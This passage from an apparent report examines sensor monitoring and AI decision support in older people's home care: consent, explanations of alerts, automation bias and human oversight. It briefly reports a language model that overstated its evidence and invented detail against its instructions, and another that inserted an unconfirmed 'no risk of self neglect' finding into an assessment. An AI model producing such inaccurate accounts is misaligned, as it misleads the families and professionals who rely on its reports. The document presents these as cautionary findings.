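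Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities involved in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". The ruling does give legal weight to what people without capacity say about their own lives, which the old test largely ignored. But it leaves people who cannot say anything worse off, because an authorisation brings in outsiders to check the arrangements, and DHSC expects the number of authorisations to fall significantly. In the annex case, the Official Solicitor worried that the council would have no active involvement beyond an annual care review and its safeguarding duties. Cameras could stay above a woman's bed for years without anyone outside the family or the care companies asking whether she still needs them. The judge rightly indicated that Article 8 called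 for at least one review, but he could do so only because the case had reached him.

According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report November 2025* (2025), Parliament legislated in 2019 to replace the existing safeguards with the Liberty Protection Safeguards, but the government delayed the change in 2023. In October 2025, the government announced a second consultation for the first half of 2026. It said the responses would inform a revised code of practice for the whole Mental Capacity Act. In its June 2026 guidance, updated in September, DHSC still directed hospitals and care homes to the existing safeguards.

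### Last year's agreement and a sensor in the bin

Suppose Mrs Ellis now has dementia. She agreed to the sensors last spring, when she understood what they were for. This week, her daughter finds the bathroom sensor in the kitchen bin and the hall sensor in a drawer. Staff at the monitoring centre can see only that two devices have stopped sending data, and the supplier offers to send someone to put them back.

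Somebody should first ask her why she took the sensors down. She may feel watched. She may not have known what a plastic box with a blinking light was, or may have thought it was a camera. If she says "I don't want that thing in there", the next step is to find out whether she can make this decision today. A practitioner could show her the sensor, explain in two sentences what it does, and ask what she thinks would happen if she fell at night without it.

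If a woman who has thrown away her sensor understands the decision and still refuses monitoring, the council should not reinstall it. She can withdraw the agreement she gave last year, even if her daughter thinks she is being foolish. The council can offer her an alternative, and it should tell her what will happen to the data it already has.

If a woman agreed to sensors last year but refuses them this week and can't follow the explanation, both her agreement and her refusal are evidence of her wishes and values. The people deciding for her need to know what she was agreeing to. If she accepted the sensors so that she could stay in her own home, that purpose may still matter to her even though the device upsets her. They might leave the bathroom unmonitored, try a bed mat that she doesn't notice, and see whether she settles. But they shouldn't assume she agrees to the mat because she doesn't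 notice it. Moving a sensor to the top of a wardrobe so that she can't find it would hide her objection without addressing it. DHSC's guidance treats covert medication of someone who objects to medicine as a possible sign of objection, so it would be odd to treat a hidden sensor as a sign of contentment.

DHSC's list of objections to confinement includes trying to leave, refusing care and pushing staff away, but not pulling out a sensor. Pulling one out could still be relevant if the sensors help to keep Mrs Ellis in. If she keeps trying to go out at night, and a door alert brings a carer who turns her round each time, her behaviour starts to look like an objection to the whole arrangement. Because she lives at home, the restrictions would have to be greater than in a care home to amount to a deprivation of liberty. If they did, or might, the council would need to apply to the Court of Protection.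 A bathroom counter and a bed mat alone would almost certainly not amount to a deprivation of liberty.

### More freedom at home, or freedom on condition

The best argument for monitoring is that it can give a person more freedom. The father in Steelgate refused home care, and his daughter says sensors let him stay in his own home. A few sensors on the wall are a small intrusion compared with a locked care home.

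The argument against is that a person isn't fully free if they must accept sensors to stay in their own home. If they take the sensors down, their family or the council may decide that they can no longer live there.

In *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults’ Autonomy in Community Smart Care* (Huang, 2026), 233 people in Hangzhou, China, with an average age of about 70, each read one of two descriptions of a care system. In the first, the system mostly recorded and displayed information, and the older person and staff discussed what to do. In the second, it monitored continuously, issued alerts and suggestions, and used them to shape the person's care. Participants rated how far they would remain in charge of their daily lives on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.66 for those who read the second description and 4.06 for those who read the first. Those who read the second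 also expected to feel more watched and to feel more strongly that the system was deciding for them.

The difference is moderate, and the experiment randomised which description people read, so the description caused it. But the second system both watched more and left less to discussion, so we can't tell from the total effect which of these people minded. Huang estimates that feeling watched and feeling replaced as decision-maker together account for about two-fifths of the effect. This estimate is less certain because participants answered all the questions in one sitting. They were also imagining a system, and nobody told them that the alternative was a care home.

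Huang then surveyed 298 people who had used or come across such services in Hangzhou and Ningbo. Those who felt that algorithms were more involved in their care also felt less in charge. People with better digital skills were less likely to connect this involvement with losing control of decisions, but their skills made no clear difference to whether they felt watched. Participants in earlier interviews had described that feeling as "always eyes in the house". Teaching Mrs Ellis how the system works might therefore help her challenge its decisions without making her more comfortable about being monitored in the bathroom.

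Both arguments depend on a comparison, and people tend to choose different ones. A council compares sensors with a care home, while the person may compare them with last year, when she lived in the same flat without monitoring. The council's comparison is fair when a care home is a real prospect and no acceptable amount of visiting would prevent it. For someone who is managing reasonably well, it exaggerates the alternative and makes almost any monitoring look generous. A useful test is to write down, before asking for consent, what care the person will get if she refuses. If she would get the same visits, and a pendant alarm if she wants one, monitoring adds an option. If nobody can say what she would get, or the alternative is a care home that no one had mentioned before the sensors came up, her agreement deserves much less weight.

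A person's silence is weak evidence that they either accept or object to being monitored. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied the use of conversational AI by 45 people with cognitive impairment, interviewing 31 of them directly and relying on doctors or relatives for the other 14. Protective features helped people with severe impairment but could restrict those with mild impairment. As impairment progressed, conflicts between safety and autonomy became less visible, because people were less able to notice or resist the limits on them. The study covered chatbots and health apps, but the same could easily happen with sensors. If clients stop complaining as their dementia advances, they have not necessarily accepted the monitoring.

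### Asking again, and planning ahead

A single signature at installation is a poor basis for years of monitoring if the person's capacity and circumstances change. Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues call for continuing negotiation and for safeguards that adapt as capacity changes. They suggest that people with dementia and their carers could help define trade-offs, such as whether to use check-in prompts instead of continuous monitoring. Meng and colleagues similarly recommend designs that adjust to the person's level of impairment. Neither paper tests whether asking for consent again leads to different decisions or leaves people feeling freer.

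It makes sense to ask for consent again when there is a new sensor, a new recipient of the data, a new kind of inference, a hospital stay, or any sign that the person dislikes the equipment. Asking every year as well would cover cases where none of these happens. Mrs Ellis would probably learn more from a printout of last week's bathroom visits, with the names of those who saw the data, than she did from the original leaflet. The 81-year-old who could edit her son's morning summary had a similar chance every day to see what was being shared about her.

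A trial period can help when a person finds it hard to imagine living with the system. The court in the Oxfordshire case considered a trial for a much larger decision, whether the woman should go back to her grandmother. All sides agreed that any return should be for a trial period, followed by a review of whether she had settled and so might be consenting. A service could do the same with sensors, and also switch them off for a week to see whether the person seems more at ease. If the person is at real risk at night, the service would need to arrange other cover first.

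Planning ahead gives a person a say in decisions that she may later be unable to make. Best interests decisions must take account of the person's wishes, beliefs and values, so a note that Mrs Ellis writes while she has capacity could guide the people who later decide for her. Specific preferences would help them more than a general statement that sensors are fine. She could write that she accepts a bed mat but no cameras, that her daughter may hear about emergencies but not look through records of her nights, and that she would put up with more monitoring if the only alternative were a care home. She could also describe how she behaves when she dislikes something, because a neighbour who knows her less well than her daughter does might mistake her silence for contentment.

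People can't foresee everything when they write a note like this. A woman who wrote "no cameras" at 82 may be terrified of being alone at 86, and one who welcomed sensors may come to hate them. When a person's present wishes are unclear, I would give more weight to her earlier limits than to her earlier permissions, because a wrongly removed sensor can go back up the next day, but nobody can undo a year of unwanted recording. That reasoning fails if she falls badly while the sensor is down, so whoever removes it should first work out who will check on her.

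## How can an automated finding be explained to the people it affects?

Mrs Ellis can object to the system's conclusion about her only if somebody tells her what it is. At least four people, including her, might want her alert explained, and each needs a different explanation.

The person being monitored needs to know what the sensors recorded, what someone thinks it means, who else knows, and how to challenge it. The operator or relative who has to act on the alert needs to know how urgent it is, what to check first, and how often such alerts turn out to be right. The nurse or social worker who answers for the decision also needs the readings, any gaps in them, and any reason to think the software is poorly suited to this person. An auditor or court may have to reconstruct events a year later from the software version, its inputs and threshold, what appeared on the screen, and what staff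 did next.

Explaining a finding does not require everyone to understand the algorithm. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, describes two studies in which participants wanted to understand the output rather than the model.

### Three explanations of one alert

Suppose the service also runs a model that estimates the risk of infection, and it gives Mrs Ellis a score of 60 per cent. The screen could explain her night in any of these ways:

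| Explanation | What it adds | What it may wrongly imply |
|---|---|---|
| "Night-time bathroom visits: 5. Usual: 2." | Something she can check against her own memory | That every visit was hers, or that an unusual night means illness |
| "Infection risk 60%. Bathroom visits: +30 points. Previous infection: +20 points." | Which information to check first | That fewer visits would make her healthier |
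| "Mrs Ellis was up repeatedly last night, which suggests a urinary infection." | A meaning that a busy daughter can grasp at once | That something in the flat detected an infection |

A motion sensor can record extra bathroom visits, which are at most a hint of a symptom, but it cannot detect an infection. Enshaeifar and colleagues say the standard for diagnosis is a pathogen found in the urine together with clinical symptoms.

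The plain count is the easiest for Mrs Ellis to dispute, because she can say that two of the visits were her niece's. A "what-if" explanation would also help, by showing her how close she was to the alert threshold. If the threshold were 3 standard deviations, the explanation could read "Four visits would not have triggered this alert". In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff preferred a bar chart of factors for routine use. Many saw the value of what-if explanations but found them too complex and slow for everyday work.

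### What a list of factors measures

The points in the second explanation are Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Imagine that the infection model has only two inputs. It gives a risk of 10 per cent to someone with two visits and no previous infection, 30 per cent with five visits alone, 20 per cent with a previous infection alone, and 60 per cent with both. The method adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

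visits = ½ × [(30 − 10) + (60 − 20)] = 30 points

previous infection = ½ × [(20 − 10) + (60 − 30)] = 20 points

Together they account for the 50 points between 10 per cent and 60 per cent. But the 10 per cent starting point was a choice. If the software instead compares Mrs Ellis with her own ordinary nights, her previous infection is already part of the comparison. Her score is still 60 per cent, but the starting risk is now 20 per cent, so the visits get all 40 remaining points and the previous infection gets none.

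Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind depends on such assumptions and that researchers should report them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same factors was below 0.5 (identical rankings would have a correlation of 1).

Even a correct list describes how the model reached its score, not why the person is ill. Martin and Haufe (2026) show this in *cc-Shapley* with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Both diabetes and a large breakfast raise blood glucose. If a patient with high glucose has eaten a lot, the breakfast explains some of the reading, so diabetes is less likely. The breakfast therefore gets a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes.

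A new water tablet could do the same in Mrs Ellis's case. It would explain some of her bathroom visits and so lower her infection score, but it wouldn't protect her from infection. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If her daughter stopped giving her tea in the evening, Mrs Ellis might visit the bathroom less often, which would lower her score while the infection continued.

Factor lists are still useful for deciding what to check. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* uses Shapley values with a model that predicts what care patients will need after leaving hospital, partly to identify data that staff should review before deciding. Bathroom visits were among the largest contributors to the predictions of Capstick and colleagues' infection model. A nurse who sees that on the screen knows to ask whether tablets or overnight guests could explain the visits.

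Clinicians may not mind if the factors listed for an alert are wrong. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses looked at correct alerts with factors from two methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the second method's factors did. The participants did not see this as a major concern as long as the alert was accurate. That is reasonable in an experiment where every alert is accurate. An operator with a list of home alerts, most of them probably false, doesn't know which ones are accurate and may be using the factors to find out.

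### When the explanation is more convincing than the data

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues (2025) asked 247 members of the public to rate explanations of what a person at home was doing. Respondents preferred explanations written by a language model to sentences built from fixed rules. The survey only included cases in which the software had identified the activity correctly.

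The researchers also looked at some of the software's mistakes. In one, it classified a person watching television as taking medicines. The rule-based explanation mentioned repeated hand gestures and presence in the dining room, which is obviously thin evidence. The language model had the same data but wrote that the person was probably handling something "such as a medicine bottle or a pill", and that the evidence "strongly supports" the prediction. It did this despite instructions not to add inferences that the data did not directly support. A daughter who read this explanation could easily conclude that her mother had taken her tablets.

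One of the daily summaries that Li and colleagues sent to an older woman's son listed a nap at a time when she was at the doctor's. The researchers then instructed the model to indicate whether sensor data confirmed each part of her routine and to note any missing or conflicting evidence. This makes the writing clumsier, but it lets the reader see which parts are guesses.

### Three kinds of statement in a care record

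A care record should make the same distinction, because people will use it long after they have forgotten the original alert. It needs to separate what someone or something observed, what the software inferred and what a professional concluded. For Mrs Ellis, it could look like this:

| Type of entry | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed by a sensor | Bathroom movement at five separate times between 11 pm and 7 am |
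| Inferred by software | Five visits by Mrs Ellis, against a usual two; infection risk 60% |
| Said or seen by people | Mrs Ellis: "Fine, only tired." Daughter: muddled at lunchtime |
| Concluded by a professional | Doctor: urinary infection, after a urine test; antibiotic prescribed |

"Five visits by Mrs Ellis" belongs in the second row because the sensor can't tell who was in the bathroom.

A language model might summarise this as "Mrs Ellis was restless and confused overnight due to a urinary infection and is now on antibiotics." This reads well, but no sensor recorded restlessness. Her daughter noticed the confusion at lunchtime, not overnight, and the infection was the doctor's conclusion. The summary also leaves out what Mrs Ellis said. A social worker who reads it next month might take "confused overnight" as evidence that she can't safely be alone at night.

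In the discussions that Lacey summarises, contributors from English councils and suppliers worried about unclear boundaries between what a person said, what AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded, and that an AI summary might shape a practitioner's judgement even if the practitioner formally signs it off. They asked how a record should show that AI helped draft it, and whether staff should use AI summaries in mental capacity assessments at all.

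Scottish Care's *Human Rights Priorities for AI in Social Care* gives an illustration in which a language model drafts assessments from a worker's dictation and inserts "no risk of self neglect" when the worker pauses. The council responds by deleting any AI-generated statement about risk unless the social worker explicitly confirms it. This is a good rule because it removes invented findings that a tired social worker might otherwise approve by not noticing them.

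### Do explanations help people reject wrong outputs?

A good explanation should make people more likely to accept a correct output and less likely to accept a wrong one. In most of the recent experiments, explanations increased acceptance of correct outputs more readily than they reduced acceptance of wrong ones, or had little effect at all. These experiments mostly involve doctors and nurses, so they provide only indirect evidence about families and home carers.

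*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows the largest risk, which is that people may abandon a correct answer after seeing a model's wrong one. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

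When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, doctors who thought that none of the sources supported the model's answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomise whether the sources looked supportive, so some of the wrong answers may simply have been more plausible. But the result is worrying, because careful doctors are supposed to check the sources.

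In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a model's predictions and explanations separately. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's prediction cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding an explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change was not statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence rose slightly with explanations, although some of them did worse than they had without.

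People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking for themselves. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that users liked explanations of suggested rota changes, but the explanations did not change how many suggestions they accepted. Eye tracking showed that users looked more at the explanation and less at the rota itself.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an older study that gave 457 clinicians a deliberately biased model to help diagnose acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when the model came with explanations, which did not help them recognise the bias. The form of explanation may also matter. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested 85 healthcare practitioners on chest X-rays and found that written explanations led to significant over-reliance. Adding a map of the relevant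 parts of the image reduced this over-reliance.

Some evidence shows that explanations can help, though a service can't assume that its own will. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones.

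Staff's doubts about an automated finding don't always protect the people it affects. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 68 health professionals, mostly nurses, invented cases with recommendations from a language model. The participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The study did not compare cases with and without explanations.

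More trust in AI advice can look like better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Explanations made them follow the advice more but did not help them spot its errors. Their accuracy improved because the advice was usually right. If only about 7 per cent of a service's infection alerts are right, an explanation that makes each alert more believable will mostly lead people to believe false alerts.

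Explanations may mislead family members more than clinicians. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI's errors, while experienced doctors resisted them better. One precaution is to have people form a view before they see the software's. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites evidence that this can reduce over-reliance, although *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) notes that designs which force people to think first are less convenient to use. For a non-urgent alert, the operator could do this with very little inconvenience by looking only at the visit count, ringing Mrs Ellis and noting what she says before opening the infection score.

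### What suppliers should publish

Suppliers have some good reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy a model that took years of data to build. Test results for small groups might identify people. If a score affects funding, applicants could learn which answers raise it. An error rate given without context can also make software look worse than it is when it is used where infections are rare.

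These reasons justify much less secrecy than suppliers might like. A supplier can publish sensitivity, specificity, the alert threshold and a description of the people in the test without revealing the model's weights. It can also combine groups too small to publish safely, and say how common the problem was in its test. Mrs Ellis has little to gain from faking bathroom visits. Gaming is a more serious concern where a score helps set someone's funding, as in Australian aged care, but the scoring rule then works like an eligibility rule, and people need to be able to read it in order to challenge it.

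Scottish Care, which represents independent care providers, wants services to publish a register of the AI they use, listing each system's purpose and data, who is accountable for it and how to complain. It also wants fairness results to be made public and contracts to require suppliers to disclose known limitations and the sources of their training data. Its members buy this software, so they have an interest in making suppliers disclose more, but the register would also expose their own choices.

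Error rates may be more useful to Mrs Ellis than a list of the factors behind her score. Nicolson and colleagues quote an argument that rigorous testing achieves what people want from explanations more directly. For example, the infection model that Fan and colleagues tested missed a much larger share of infections in women than in men. A woman whose family is reassured when no alert appears would want to know that, and no explanation of her own score would reveal it.

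### What a person needs to contest a result

Suppose the council proposes to end Mrs Ellis's evening visit because the software reports that she manages well at night. Whatever the law entitles her to, she can't challenge the proposal unless she knows that software played a part. She then needs the dates and readings, what the software inferred from them, the rule or threshold it used, and the name of the person who decided she no longer needs the visit. She may also need someone to go through this information with her.

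With that information, she could point out that her niece stayed for three of the nights, or that the nights are calm because a carer helps her to bed. Someone with the power to change the decision has to hear this, and the visit should continue in the meantime, because a successful challenge would be little help if she had already fallen. If she is right, the council should correct the record and tell everyone who received the original finding.

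The woman in Li and colleagues' trial messaged her son to correct the report of a nap and suggested that the summary should just say she had woken up alive. He took the suggestion as a joke and the correction as feedback, and the researchers then rewrote the model's instructions. A council client has no research team reading her messages, so the alert or letter needs to give her the name and telephone number of someone who can correct the finding.

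## Does a person who reviews the score really make the decision?

Naming a person on Mrs Ellis's letter helps her only if that person has decision authority, meaning the power to decide what is done and responsibility for the decision. Care companies often promise that somebody has this authority. Ryan Person of Priority Life Care, an American operator of homes for older people, told Senior Housing News in November 2026 that "AI informs the decisions but doesn't make care decisions". A company can mean this sincerely and still give its staff too little time or information to make those decisions.

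### Four degrees of control

Software can inform, recommend, act unless someone stops it, or act alone. The easiest way to tell which kind a service has is to ask what happens if nobody looks at the screen.

| Degree of control | Example | If nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | "Night-time bathroom visits: 5. Usual: 2." | Nobody rings Mrs Ellis, even if she is ill |
| Recommends | "End the evening visit." | The visit continues |
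| Acts unless stopped | "The evening visit will end on Friday unless you object." | The visit ends |
| Acts alone | The software takes the visit off the rota and tells the carer | The visit has already ended |

A council would probably refuse to buy software that cut visits unless someone objected. It could still end up with something similar after a series of small changes. Suppose Mrs Ellis's service starts with a plain list of alerts. The list grows, so the supplier sorts it by risk score. Operators rarely reach the bottom, so the software starts closing low-scoring alerts at the end of each shift. It then adds recommendations, which operators can accept with one click but can reject only by giving a written reason. A manager notices that operators accept nearly all the recommendations and gives each of them more homes to cover. The software now acts unless someone stops it, although nobody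 decided that it should.

A policy that "a person decides" could have the same wording however many alerts that person has to review. In an eight-hour shift with 60 alerts, an operator has eight minutes for each, which is enough to ring Mrs Ellis and then her daughter. With 240 alerts, the operator has two minutes for each.

A system that acts unless someone stops it can be fair if the person affected has a real chance to object, as the 81-year-old did with her son's morning summary.

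### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, despite evidence to the contrary. It can lead someone to act on a false alert, or to ignore signs of illness because no alert came.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

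Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors averaged 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for those who received error-free advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better alone.

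In the experiment that most resembles work in a monitoring centre, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about remotely monitored patients from 0 to 10. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the algorithm was most wrong, their performance got more than 100 per cent worse, although they could always see the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. Some also saw notes on the relevant data, but these had very little effect compared with the solid red bar that showed the prediction.

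Other experiments found much more resistance to wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of them, or about 7 per cent, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one the AI had suggested. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The 7 per cent understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the AI was right in many of the 560 cases.

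The same caution applies to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). In its trial, adopting a wrong AI answer caused harm in 12 of 5,264 readings, but the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so about one in ten of its errors led to harm. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists gave up about a third of their correct answers when their AI model was wrong.

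Warnings may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 doctors trained in AI on six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Doctors who saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw no warnings. The benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the traffic light will fail when all the models make the same mistake.

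None of these experiments tested home carers or monitoring centre operators. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing* (2026), a review of the research, found limited evidence from those settings, mostly from development, validation or early use. An operator with two minutes and no medical training is unlikely to resist wrong advice better than a radiologist, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

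### Too many alerts and too little practice

Staff can also stop believing the software. *Deciding with the machine* illustrates alert fatigue with a hospital nurse who gets her third sepsis alert of the night for patients who seem stable when she examines them. After weeks of false alerts, she dismisses the alerts by reflex. In the article's second example, by contrast, a new member of staff delays reporting that a patient is getting worse because "the system did not flag anything".

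The same operator could easily dismiss too many alerts and also read too much into their absence. If 7 per cent of alerts are right, an operator who dismisses every alert will be correct 93 per cent of the time. This feels like good judgement until someone she didn't ring goes into hospital. If she gets no alerts about Mrs Ellis for a month, she may also assume that Mrs Ellis is well.

Loss of skill takes longer to notice. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken people's skills. A carer who has always relied on sensors may get little practice at noticing an untouched kitchen or a change in how someone walks. Experience gave the radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions, so a service that lets its staff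 lose their skills also makes them less able to catch the software's mistakes.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by software, some stressed that staff could use their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assume people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, when most of the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably. An agency can also easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having somebody click "approve".

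Green also argues that if a council doubts that a risk score is accurate enough to use, adding a reviewer makes the purchase look safe without making the score any better. When something goes wrong, the council and the supplier can blame the reviewer. He describes how Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people worried about it.

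His best example is a Wisconsin case about a score that predicts reoffending. The court allowed judges to consider the score because they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use the score if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it does change some, the judge's independence is weaker protection than the court supposed.

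Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. For Mrs Ellis, this means the council would have to answer the hardest questions before it installed anything, instead of leaving them to an operator at eight in the morning. This process would be a lot of work for a simple alert that prompts a telephone call, but it makes much more sense for a score that can reduce someone's care.

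### When overruling the software makes results worse

The opposite worry is that reviewers will interfere with predictions that are better than their own. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this case in 1954, and later evidence has mostly supported him. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 studies that compared professional judgement with a fixed formula, and found that the formula was almost always at least as accurate. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, calculated that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

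A formula gives a fact the same weight every time, but a professional may give it more weight after a bad week or a recent tragedy. People can be good at collecting facts and still be poor at combining them. If an operator lowers Mrs Ellis's infection score because she "sounded fine", and does the same for everyone who sounds fine, the operator may miss more infections than the software alone would have.

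Green also thinks that people often override algorithms in harmful ways, and points to American judges who detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release. But while Meehl's work is a reason to trust a well-tested formula over a reviewer's hunch, Green argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm only when people can correct it, and they can't, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

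Adding a skilled person to a strong system does not guarantee an improvement. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials in which doctors used language models to diagnose patients or decide on treatment. The models often helped the doctors, but doctors with models did not automatically outperform the models alone.

Child protection provides the most useful evidence for reconciling these findings. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 cases in an American county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, the teams could look at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years, but they were free to ignore it. Children in these families had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group,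 although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups.

The teams did not choose which children to investigate by score alone. The score came from past records, which the workers could already see, so they knew roughly what it covered. Their notes suggest that having the score freed them to discuss what it left out, such as a recent change in the family. They may also have considered whether an investigation would help, which the score did not measure. Similarly, Mrs Ellis could have a high risk of falling that nobody can do much to reduce, while a lamp in the hall could be enough to make a neighbour with a lower score safer.

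Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the drop in injuries, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a trial group in which software made the decisions. The setting was also unusually favourable to human review, since five people discussing a case are more likely to notice a mistake than one person working through a list.

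Staff's judgement can also be one of the inputs to the score. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a hospital warning system that uses signs of nurses' concern in patients' records. A home care service could record carers' observations, such as "not herself today", in a standard form and test whether they improve the predictions. Staff would then supply the facts that no sensor can record, and software would combine all the facts, which formulas do well.

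A reviewer adds most when she has relevant information that the software lacks. She has good grounds to overrule the score if she rings Mrs Ellis and learns that a niece stayed the night, but probably not if she has only looked at the same five bathroom visits as the software and feels unconvinced.

### The people who do the reviewing

The Pakistani doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case. Few people who review alerts in social care can count on having that much time, and many have had little preparation for reviewing them.

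Kwan, Dickins and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Technology to Deliver In-Home Aged Care Services*, surveyed 226 staff at one Australian home care provider. Sixty-four per cent worked part-time or casually, and about half had worked in home care for five years or less. Care aides and therapy assistants made up 42 per cent and nurses 2 per cent. Home care staff usually work alone, without technical support on hand. The researchers recruited whoever was willing to answer, so the figures don't describe the whole workforce, but they give an idea of who might receive an alert.

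Each person who might review Mrs Ellis's score lacks something important for making a good decision. Her carer sees her in person but probably can't change her care package. The operator has the data but has never met her. A social worker can propose changes to the package but may see her only at reviews. Her daughter knows her best but isn't trained to read risk scores, and may be too frightened of another fall to judge them calmly. At least two of these people would need to talk to each other to make a good decision.

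*We Are the Dirty Hands* (Green, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops held in September and November 2024 with 18 home care aides and six nursing assistants from care facilities in the United States. The workers discussed an imagined system of home sensors, a voice assistant and an app for carers, and said what they would change. In the introductory video, the software predicts that Mr Jones is at greater risk of falling. His carer, Maria, gets the alert while she is doing the laundry and has to persuade him to do a balance exercise.

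The aides expected to have to learn the system, explain it to sceptical clients and take the blame when it failed. One had already been blamed when water from a heated toilet in a care facility, which she didn't know how to operate, burned her client. The nursing assistants were less worried about their jobs, and could pass a concern to a nurse who had formal responsibility for clinical decisions. An aide alone in someone's home might have to work out for herself what an alert meant.

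To address these problems, participants suggested redesigns that would send different alerts to carers, relatives and doctors. One aide designed a button for logging what she had done, so that camera footage would not be the only record of her work. Another wanted a sign showing when the family was watching. Some also wanted to monitor their clients more closely, and their ideas included an ankle monitor and a leash. Giving care workers more say would therefore not necessarily protect their clients' privacy.

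Green and colleagues conclude that an alert should state what its recipient is expected to do and when to pass it on, and that a carer should not have to judge its medical significance just because she is in the room. The study was small, all 18 aides were Pacific Islanders, and nobody had used the system, so it is better evidence of what care workers fear than of how often those fears come true.

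### Who answers for a mistake?

Joe Jedlowski, who runs the American company Distinctive Living, told Senior Housing News that anyone whose name is on a decision must "own the outcome". That standard is reasonable for someone who had a real choice, but unfair to someone whose name is there only because the software required a click.

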